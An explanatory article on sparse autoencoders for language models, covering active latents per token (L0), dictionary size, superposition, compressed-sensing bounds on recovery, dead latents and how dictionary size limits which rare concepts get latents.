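# Active latents per token and dictionary size in sparse autoencoders for language models

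## What a sparse autoencoder is and the two numbers that describe it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers train them mostly on large language models, whose internal states are lists of thousands of numbers that mean little individually. They hope the learned directions are meaningful, so that a person could tell what the model is representing at a given word. The technique descends from sparse coding, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed in the 1990s for images and other signals. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was among the early papers to apply it to language models.

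Two numbers describe any such autoencoder. The dictionary size, or width, is the number of directions on the list, and the L0 is the number in use at a given token. In practice, the width is far larger than the L0. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, with widths from about 16,000 to about a million and L0 targets between 10 and 150. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen team, 2026) has widths of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 and an L0 of 50 or 100.

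### Activation vectors, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it has an activation vector x for each token, which is a list of d numbers. In the Qwen models, d ranges from 2,048 to 5,120. Work on larger models has mostly used the residual stream, the vector that every layer takes as input and adds its output to.

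Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that properties of the text correspond to directions in this d-dimensional space. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) suggest in *Sparse but Wrong* that the activation vector for the token "Canada" may be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", each scaled by how strongly the property is present. A property that the language model represents in this way is called a feature. The model can presumably represent many other features, such as past tense, a line of Python or a rude tone, that add nothing to the vector at "Canada".

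A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a model with d = 4,096 could represent at most 4,096 features. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than this by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with d.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing extra features causes interference, because when directions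 are not quite perpendicular, one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. Interference does less harm when few features are present at once, which is why the network stored more features as they became rarer.

It is less certain whether large language models work like this. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats both the directions and the superposition as hypotheses. The usual evidence for superposition is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but the survey notes that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Some features also seem to need more than one direction, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) acknowledges. An autoencoder can't settle the question by itself, because it returns a sum of directions whatever the true form of the representation.

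### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector x into N activations, most of them zero, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here N is the dictionary size. W_enc has N rows of d numbers, and each row works as a template: the better x matches it, the higher the score. The function σ sets low scores to zero. In the simplest version it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. W_dec has N columns of d numbers, and column i is a direction w_i. So the second equation just says

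x̂ = b_dec + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_N w_N

with most of the terms missing. One entry of the dictionary, meaning a direction together with the rule for when it fires, is a latent. The L0 on a token, written k, is the number of activations a_i that are not zero. Papers usually report its average over many tokens.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(a)

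The first term of the training loss is the squared distance between the activation vector x and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty S, weighted by the coefficient λ, that grows as more latents fire. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with N ≥ 2d could copy x exactly by using one latent for the positive part and one for the negative part of each coordinate, and the resulting latents would tell us nothing new about x.

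An example small enough to work out by hand has d = 2, N = 4 and a single token with x = (2, 1). Suppose the encoder's templates are the same as the decoder's directions, every encoder bias is −1, and the decoder bias is zero.

| Latent | Direction w | Match w · x | After the bias | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1 | −2 | 0 |
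| 4 | (0, −1) | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Two latents are active, so the L0 is 2. The reconstruction is (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8), and the squared error is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20.

The bias counters interference. A token with x = (1.5, 0) lies exactly along the first direction, yet it also scores 0.9 on the second. The bias pushes that second score below zero, so latent 2 does not fire, but it also cuts the activation of latent 1 from 1.5 to 0.5. Much of the work on better autoencoders since 2023 has gone into determining whether a latent fires separately from estimating how strongly it fires.

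### How training sets the L0

Gradient descent can't minimise the L0 directly, because a tiny change to a weight almost never changes a count, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues therefore penalised the L1, the sum of the activations, which does have a slope. The trainer sets the penalty's weight, λ, before training and measures the resulting L0 afterwards. The directions also need a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction, without changing the L0 or the reconstruction.

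The L1 penalty has a worse defect, known as shrinkage. It can make the autoencoder less accurate without making it any sparser. In the example, activations of 1.25 and 1.25 would reconstruct (2, 1) perfectly, but with λ = 0.8 their loss is 0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0. Activations of 1 and 1 also use two latents and reconstruct the input less accurately, yet their loss is only 0.20 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, which give each latent its own learned threshold. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The penalty is L0 itself, which has no useful slope for training, so training estimates how the average loss would change if a threshold moved, using the tokens whose scores fall close to it. The L0 still depends on λ, although McDougall and colleagues steer it by penalising its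 squared distance from a chosen target.

TopK autoencoders don't use the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept the k largest scores on each token, set the rest to zero and trained on squared error alone. This fixes the L0 in advance, but it applies the same k to every token.

BatchTopK requires k active latents per token only on average. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) kept the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens. Some tokens then had one active latent and others more than 80. The tokens with the fewest were mostly the marker that opens a text, which carries little information. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection within the batch, so the latents active on a token no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

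An L0 of 50 can mean that 50 latents are active on every token, or that the number varies widely between tokens and averages 50. The average is usually enough for comparing dictionaries, but it is a poor guide to how many latents are active on any particular token.

### Measuring what the reconstruction loses

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², or reconstruction error, depends on how long the activation vectors are, and that varies a lot between layers. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation vector. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, and one minus it is the fraction of variance explained. If the mean in the worked example were (0, 0), the baseline error would be 2² + 1² = 5, and the autoencoder would leave 0.20 / 5 = 4% unexplained. (Real evaluations average over many tokens before dividing.)

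This measure treats all errors of a given size alike, regardless of how much they affect the language model's predictions. Downstream loss measures that effect. The evaluator replaces x with x̂ in the middle of the language model's computation, runs the later layers as usual, and records how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) made downstream loss their primary measure in *Gemma Scope*. On Gemma 2, they found that the fraction of variance unexplained was roughly the same for the residual stream as for the outputs of individual sublayers, but the downstream loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because everything later in the network depends on that one vector, so even small errors in it significantly worsen predictions.

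The two measures can also respond differently to the L0. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared L0 targets of 80 and 160 on Qwen3-1.7B. The larger L0 barely changed the variance explained, while the downstream loss generally improved. (In their models attention outputs did worst on downstream loss, unlike in Gemma 2, so it is unclear which part of a network is most sensitive.)

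Setting the activation vector to zero increases downstream loss, and some papers report the percentage of that increase that the reconstruction avoids. These percentages make reconstructions look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages a language model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The largest autoencoder of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scores 98.2%, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

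### Latents, features and the gap between the two numbers

The firing frequency of latent i, written p_i, is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. A latent that never fires over a long sample is dead, and the others are alive. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. By that definition, 7% of their 16 million latents were dead, and without countermeasures the share in their experiments reached 90%. The cut-off is a convention, but it strongly affects the count. Barez and colleagues mention 0.01% of tokens as a possible threshold, which would count a latent as dead even if it fired once in 20,000 tokens, or about 500 times in Gao and colleagues' 10 million. Counts of dead latents are therefore hard to compare across papers. N also overstates how many latents an autoencoder uses, because it includes the dead ones.

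An alive latent may match a feature, meaning something that the language model is supposed to represent, but it may also blend several features or capture only a narrow part of one. Early papers used "feature" for both, and Lieberum and colleagues switched to "latent" for the learned direction to keep them apart. Anyone with the autoencoder's weights can list and count its latents, but there is no agreed list of features to check them against, or even an agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last, while admitting that it is slightly circular.

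L0 is the number of latents active on one token, while N is the number in the whole dictionary, which is used for every token in every text. Fifty latents may fire on "Canada" and a completely different 50 on a semicolon in a computer program. With a TopK autoencoder, the trainer chooses L0 and N separately.

A dictionary can have far more latents than are active on any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 33,554,432 latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. About 65% of the latents were dead, leaving nearly 12 million alive, or more than 39,000 for each one active on a typical token. It is not obvious why the dictionary should need millions of latents if fewer than 300 can describe so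 much of the model's activations at one token.

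## Why few latents per token can go with millions in the dictionary

A latent that fires on one token in a million adds one entry to the dictionary and one millionth to the average L0. A dictionary can therefore hold many rare latents while only a few dozen are active on a typical token. Whether a vector of a few thousand numbers can represent such a code is a question of geometry, and the answer depends much less on the dictionary size than on the number of active latents.

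### L0 as a sum of firing frequencies

Suppose someone runs an autoencoder over T tokens and makes a large table, with a 1 wherever a latent is active on a token and a 0 everywhere else. The 1s for a single token add up to its L0. The 1s for latent i, divided by T, give its firing frequency p_i. The total number of 1s is the same whether one adds by token or by latent, so

average L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

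and the mean firing frequency across the dictionary is L0/N.

The average number of latents active per token is the sum of their firing rates, even if they don't fire independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy dataset with five features, each present in 40% of inputs. One of the five tended to occur with the other four, but the average number present at once was still 5 × 0.4 = 2. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, fewer than 300 of the 33.5 million latents are active per token, so a latent fires on average less than once in 110,000 tokens.

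The best data on how L0 changes with N come from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an old language model with d = 768, doubling the width each time and keeping the training text and sparsity penalty the same. Because they fixed the penalty rather than k, L0 could vary.

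| N | Average L0 | Mean firing frequency (L0/N) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% (1 token in 22) | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.6% (1 in 39) | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.4% (1 in 72) | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 0.71% (1 in 140) | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 0.36% (1 in 280) | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 0.17% (1 in 573) | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.086% (1 in 1,159) | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.045% (1 in 2,239) | 1.14 |

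The dictionary grew 128-fold while L0 grew by only 25%, so the mean firing frequency fell about a hundredfold. Nearly all of the increase in L0 came before N = 6,144. After that, the dictionary grew 16-fold and the error fell by 30%, while L0 stayed between 42 and 44. Leask and colleagues also list two dictionaries for the larger Gemma 2 2B, where L0 fell slightly, from 43.4 to 41.5, as N doubled from 16,384 to 32,768.

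The L0 of about 44 depends on the penalty, and a smaller λ would presumably have raised it for all eight dictionaries. Researchers disagree about whether a particular L0 is right for a given model. But the GPT-2 results show that a much larger dictionary can reconstruct better with nearly the same number of active latents.

### What an added latent does to L0

The effect on L0 depends on what the added latents do. Suppose a larger dictionary has a latent for a chemical element that the smaller one could not represent, and this latent fires on one token in 50,000. If nothing else changes, L0 rises by 0.00002. Ten thousand such latents would raise it by 0.2.

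Suppose the larger dictionary replaces a latent for numbers, which fires on 1% of tokens, with one for years (0.4%) and one for all other numbers (0.6%). The new latents never fire together, and between them they cover the same tokens as the old one, so N rises by one and L0 stays the same. If they overlapped on 0.1% of all tokens while still covering the same 1%, L0 would rise by 0.001.

A latent for a combination of features lowers L0. Leask and colleagues give the example of shapes that come in three kinds and three colours. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape has six latents and needs two of them for a blue square, while a dictionary with one latent for each pairing has nine and needs only one. If all nine pairings are equally common, L0, which is the sum of the firing frequencies, falls from 6 × 1/3 = 2 to 9 × 1/9 = 1. A latent that replaces m others on a fraction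 q of tokens lowers L0 by (m − 1)q. The sparsity penalty favours such latents even when colour and shape are unrelated, so a low L0 does not prove that the latents are the natural parts.

Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Adding latents with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary raised L0, while replacing existing latents with the larger dictionary's versions lowered it on average. These opposing effects probably explain much of why L0 changed so little with dictionary size. The widest dictionary has 97,536 more latents than the narrowest, but only 8.7 more are active per token.

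### A long tail of rare latents

Even without combinations, L0 can grow very slowly if each new latent is rarer than the last. In an invented example, the i-th most common latent fires on a fraction p_i = 10/(i + 20) of tokens. The most common latent fires on 48% of tokens, the thousandth on about 1%, and the millionth on one token in 100,000. L0 is the sum of these fractions, which is close to 10 × ln((N + 20.5)/20.5) for a dictionary of N latents, so every doubling of the dictionary adds about 7 to L0, no matter how large the dictionary already is.

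With a somewhat steeper tail, p_i = 250/(i + 60)^1.5, the frequencies start out much the same, and the most common latent is active on 52% of tokens. But their sum converges, so even an infinite dictionary would have an L0 of only about 64.

| N | L0 if p_i = 10/(i + 20) | L0 if p_i = 250/(i + 60)^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 67 | 60 |
| 1,048,576 | 108 | 64 |
| 33,554,432 | 143 | 64 |

With the first tail, the 16,384 most common latents make up less than 2% of the million-latent dictionary but account for 67 of the 108 latents active per token. Most latents in the dictionary are rarely active.

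How L0 grows with N depends on how fast p_i falls with i, so the identity alone does not guarantee a small L0. If p_i falls like 1/i, L0 grows logarithmically. If p_i falls like 1/i^a for a fixed a > 1, L0 approaches a finite limit. If p_i falls like 1/√i, L0 grows like √N, and a dictionary 64 times larger has about eight times as many active latents per token.

Real dictionaries also have a long tail of rare latents, though they don't match the illustration closely. McDougall and colleagues measured firing frequencies in Gemma Scope 2 over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that most latents were rare. No latent fired on more than 10% of tokens, because they had added a strong penalty on high-frequency latents. In the first illustration, 80 latents fire on at least 10% of tokens, and they contribute 16 to L0.

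The formula 10/(i + 20) fits the smallest GPT-2 dictionary but not the largest. Summed over all latents, it gives an L0 of 36 or 37 at N = 768, close to the measured 35.2, but 85 at N = 98,304, almost twice the measured 43.9. Either the added latents were rarer than the formula assumes, or the larger dictionaries used fewer active latents by combining features, or both. The average L0 can't distinguish these cases because it is only the sum of the latents' firing frequencies.

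### How many dimensions a sparse code needs

We still need to explain how a vector of d numbers could determine which few of a million latents are active. Without the bias term, the decoder computes x = Wa, where a is the code, the list of N activations. Recovering a from x means solving d equations for N unknowns. When N is greater than d, there are generally infinitely many solutions, so we need extra information to pick one out.

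Sparsity can be that information. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Its central result, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) apply to language models in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, is that for suitable directions, such as random ones, a code with k nonzero entries is exactly recoverable when

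d ≥ C × k × ln(N/k)

for some constant C. The recovery method is to take, out of all the codes that reproduce x, the one whose absolute activations have the smallest sum.

The logarithm comes from counting. There are roughly (eN/k)^k ways to choose k latents out of N, and the number of measurements needed to distinguish them grows with the logarithm of that count. The result is very lopsided:

| N | k | k × ln(N/k) |
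|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 921 |
| 2,000,000 | 100 | 990 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 100 | 1,612 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 1,703 |

Starting from a million latents with 100 active, doubling the dictionary size raises the requirement by 7%, while doubling the number of active latents raises it by 85%. Making the dictionary a thousand times larger raises the requirement less than doubling the number of active latents does.

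Comparisons with real models depend on the constant C. In simulations, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found a sharp transition to near-perfect recovery at a C of about 2. At that value, 100 active latents out of a million need about 1,840 dimensions, slightly fewer than the 2,048 of Qwen3-1.7B. But the simulated measurements were suitably random, and the directions in a trained network may not be. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone applying the guarantee to a trained network must check that its directions have the required property.

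The lopsidedness also appears when the dictionary shrinks. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers a dictionary that describes every input exactly with at most K entries. If the directions are well-behaved and the inputs include a rich enough range of feature combinations, a dictionary with even one fewer entry must use at least 2K entries on some input. This is a worst-case result, so the average L0 may hardly change if only a few tokens need the missing entry.

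### When a vector has only one sparse code

Two different codes can produce the same vector. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120° apart. They are as widely spaced as three directions in a plane can be, but they add up to zero. If all three latents are active with strength 1, they produce the same vector as if none were active, and no method could distinguish the two cases from that vector.

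If every set of 2k directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, each vector x has at most one code with k or fewer active latents. To see why, suppose two different codes of this kind give the same x. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and gives the zero vector, so some set of at most 2k directions is linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* states the condition in this form. At best it allows k up to d/2, but it is impractical because nobody can check every set of 200 directions in a dictionary of a million, and finding the sparsest code is intractable in general.

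In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad proved a condition that only requires comparing directions in pairs. Let μ be the mutual coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. If a vector has a code with k active latents and

k < ½ × (1 + 1/μ)

then no other code for that vector is as sparse, and the smallest-sum method finds it. If the directions were all perpendicular, μ would be 0 and there would be no limit on k. The more the two most similar directions overlap, the fewer active latents the condition allows.

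In a large dictionary some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound, which *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* uses as its starting point, is

μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

With 1,000,000 latents in 4,096 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine between two latent directions is at least 0.0156, so the Donoho–Elad condition can guarantee recovery of at most 32 active latents, even with the best arrangement of directions. Guaranteeing recovery of 100 would take about 38,000 dimensions. A learned dictionary does much worse than the best arrangement. A single pair of latents with a cosine of 0.5, such as two closely related latents produced by feature splitting, reduces the guarantee to one active latent for the entire dictionary.

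This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that fails it may still give a unique code for nearly every vector that occurs. Shi and colleagues explain that arguments from pairwise overlap stop working once k reaches the order of √d. The k × ln(N/k) result covers larger k because it uses a stronger property, restricted isometry, which means that any small set of directions, taken as a group, is close to perpendicular. This property is hard to verify for a given dictionary, but suitable random directions have it with high probability.

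### Why the encoder does worse than the bounds allow

The recovery guarantees assume a solver that works on each vector separately, often in many steps. A sparse autoencoder's encoder instead compares x with N templates in a single pass and applies a threshold to each score. Whether one latent fires therefore does not affect the others, except through the ranking in TopK and BatchTopK.

In the earlier four-latent example, the encoder needed a bias to suppress latent 2's false score on the token (1.5, 0). A step-by-step solver would assign 1.5 to latent 1 and subtract its contribution, which leaves a remainder of zero and so no score for latent 2. The bias is cruder because it also sets latent 2 to zero when it is really present at a strength of 0.5.

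A better template would not solve the problem, because in that dictionary any template that scores latent 2's direction positively also scores at least one other latent's direction positively. With as many dimensions as latents, one could choose templates that avoid this confusion, but a dictionary with N much larger than d has too few dimensions for that.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version. When codes have up to k ≥ 2 active features and N is greater than d, an encoder of this kind cannot recover every code, even where compressed sensing can. It computes its N scores linearly from d numbers, so the scores can vary in only d independent ways. The resulting shortfall against the best sparse code is the "amortisation gap". In their experiments on synthetic data, more elaborate encoders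 recovered the codes substantially better with little extra computation. On GPT-2, encoders with several layers gave more interpretable latents.

Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions it takes if a single linear map must read back every possible k-sparse code to within a fixed error. A number of order k² × log N is enough, and at least order (k²/log k) × log(N/k) is necessary. N still enters only through a logarithm, so the number of features can still be exponential in d. But the cost of active features is now nearly quadratic. For k = 100, k² alone is 10,000, more than the d of any Qwen or Gemma model discussed here. They also showed that adding a bias and an activation function to the map hardly helps. (The lower bound doesn't strictly apply to 100 active latents out of a million. Its proof would require an error tolerance above 2.2, for feature values between −1 and 1.)

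The quadratic requirement comes from guaranteeing a result for every possible input, including the worst case. Sparse autoencoders would work much worse than they do if it applied to ordinary text. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. With 100 features active at strength 1 and d = 4,096, the overlaps mostly cancel, and their combined effect on another latent's score is typically about √(100/4,096) = 0.16. In the worst case, all 100 overlaps have the same sign and the effect is 100/64 = 1.6, which is more than the score of 1 that a feature gets when it is present.

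*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) dropped that requirement. For a given set of active features, a d of order k × log N is enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability. The logarithm remains because so many inactive latents could fire by mistake. Among a million of them, the largest chance effect would be around five times the typical one, or 0.8 in the same example. So an encoder for 100 active latents out of a million in 4,096 dimensions would be right about most latents on most tokens, but with little margin.

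Trained autoencoders seem to recover features less well than compressed sensing allows. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* compared them with an iterative solver on synthetic data, scoring each by the average correlation between true and recovered features. The solver's score rose sharply to nearly 1 once the number of dimensions, d, passed the compressed-sensing threshold. The autoencoders' scores stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 at every d. Replacing the encoder with the solver while keeping the autoencoder's learned directions did not eliminate the difference, so the directions were also partly wrong. The latents active on a token may therefore not be the features present there, and L0 may not be the number of those features.

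### The sizes of released dictionaries

Recent releases include several combinations of N and L0 for each language model. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The two Qwen releases are from 2026. The last column gives k × ln(N/k) for the largest N and L0 in each row, for comparison with d.

| Release | Language model | d | N | L0 | k × ln(N/k) |
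|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 768 | 768 to 98,304 | 35 to 44 | 339 |
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues (two dictionaries) | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384; 32,768 | 43.4; 41.5 | 277 |
| Templeton and colleagues (largest dictionary) | Claude 3 Sonnet | not public | 33,554,432 | under 300 | under 3,490 |
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 10 to 150 (targets) | 1,328 |
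| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 10 to 150 (targets) | 1,328 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 | 649 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 32,768; 131,072 | 50; 100 | 718 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | about 16,000; 65,000 | 80 or 160 | 962 |

In most rows, d is at least twice k × ln(N/k), which is about what was needed in the simulations. The exception is Gemma 3 270M, which has 640 dimensions. Its million-latent dictionary with a target L0 of 150 would need more than 1,300, even with C = 1. The autoencoder may still reconstruct the vectors well, but there is little reason to expect that a vector determines which 150 latents should be active. At the smallest L0 target, 10, the dictionary would need only 116 dimensions with the same C.

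These numbers mostly reflect the trainers' choices and are weak evidence of how many features the models have. Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* generally recommends the middle widths, about 65,000 or 262,000 latents, with an L0 between 30 and 60.

The L0 in the table is the exact count on every token for *Qwen-Scope*, which uses TopK, but an average for Gemma Scope 2 and the dictionaries of He and colleagues, which use JumpReLU. If latents fired independently, the variance of the count would be at most L0. With an average of 50, the standard deviation would be at most about 7, and nearly all tokens would have between 30 and 70 active latents. The BatchTopK dictionaries described earlier ranged from one active latent to more than 80, too wide a spread for independent firing, so many latents must tend to fire together. The number of dimensions needed depends on each token's k, so codes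 are hardest to recover for the tokens with the most active latents.

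## Rare concepts and the dictionary size they require

Rare latents add almost nothing to L0, but each one takes up a slot in the dictionary. The required dictionary size therefore depends mostly on how rare the concepts it should cover are. The best measurements, from Claude 3 Sonnet, suggest that a dictionary with N alive latents tends to have one for a concept if that concept is mentioned at least about once per N tokens of training text.

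### The completeness study on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues also trained two smaller dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576 and 4,194,304 latents, in addition to the one with 33,554,432 described earlier. All three use the residual stream halfway through the model and have an L0 below 300. The researchers wanted to know how completely each dictionary covered a family of concepts, such as the world's major cities.

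"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested each concept by giving the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five latents with the largest activations on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. Under this fairly strict standard, an explanation that mentioned mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, while one that said "especially" Feynman barely did.

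Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Chemical elements that the training text mentioned often almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

The researchers then measured this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often the name occurred in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. The count is imperfect because a search for "lead" also finds the verb. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which latents started to appear was similar in all four categories.

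For each dictionary, the chance of finding a latent for a concept passed 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one over the number of alive latents. Rescaling the frequencies by that number made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide.

| Total latents | Dead | Alive latents | One over alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
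| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million |

Templeton and colleagues speculate that this is related to Zipf's law, according to which the i-th most common item in a collection has a frequency proportional to 1/i. If a dictionary has latents for roughly the N most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts has a frequency proportional to 1/N, which is the pattern in the table.

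A latent usually fires much more often than this threshold. In the largest dictionary, alive latents fire on average just under once per 39,000 tokens, about 300 times the threshold. This is partly because a few common latents raise the average, and partly because the study counted names, while many country latents, for example, also fire on text that describes the country without naming it.

It is unclear whether concepts lack latents because they are rare in the autoencoders' training data or because they are rare in Claude's. The two datasets were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. If Claude represents rare concepts only weakly, some of them may have no latent for that reason, and a larger dictionary would not help.

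### A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens

If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents, 85 times as many as the largest Claude dictionary had. If 65% of latents were dead, as in that dictionary, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion latents in total. For a language model with d = 4,096, even a billion latents would require about 8 trillion weights in the encoder and decoder.

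This is the size needed for a latent that stands for that concept alone. Templeton and colleagues point out that the reconstruction may still contain the information without such a latent. In their example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York state could together identify New York City. The reconstruction may likewise still contain information about the London boroughs that have no latent of their own, but someone who reads the list of latents will not find them. This matters if the purpose of the dictionary is to list what the model represents.

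### Dead latents and the need for more data

The threshold depends on the number of alive latents, so making a dictionary larger helps less than its total size suggests. The largest Claude dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many alive latents.

Better training can avoid most of this loss. Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, which leaves about 15 million alive, more than in the Claude dictionary of twice the size. They credit initializing each latent's encoder template to equal its decoder direction, and adding a second loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. The two dictionaries are for different language models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of these changes, but far more latents died when Gao and colleagues trained without the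 changes.

Both groups counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens, but this test is unreliable for very rare latents. Suppose a latent fires independently on each token with a chance of 1 in 11.7 million, the threshold for the largest Claude dictionary. It would be counted as dead 43% of the time. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens would be counted as dead 99% of the time, even if it worked perfectly. Some of the 65% counted as dead may have been merely rare, although nobody knows how many.

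The training data must also contain enough examples of a concept for a latent to learn it. If that number is fixed, the training data must grow in proportion to N, as Templeton and colleagues note. Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens, in which a one-in-a-billion concept occurs about 40 times. If a latent needed a thousand examples, learning that concept would take a trillion tokens. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so if both grow 85-fold, compute grows about 7,000-fold.

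In practice, data requirements have grown more slowly so far. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew as about N^0.6 for GPT-2 small and N^0.65 for GPT-4. They say this can't continue indefinitely. At an exponent of 0.65 and a fixed L0, making the dictionary 100 times larger leaves the average latent with a fifth as many active tokens to train on, and with further growth it would eventually have almost none. The average error can also converge before rare latents are well trained, because they hardly affect it.

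### Which features get a latent

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple model of why common concepts get latents first. They treat training as the problem of distributing N latents among the features to minimize total loss.

Feature i is present on a fraction p_i of tokens, and the autoencoder assigns it n_i latents. Let L_i(n_i) be the average loss, including the sparsity penalty, on a token where this feature is the only one present. Training then minimises

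p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

subject to n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N.

The losses add up like this only if each latent serves a single feature and different features lie in perpendicular parts of the activation space. Neither assumption is quite true, and Michaud and colleagues say they accept both for convenience. Superposition means that features are not all perpendicular.

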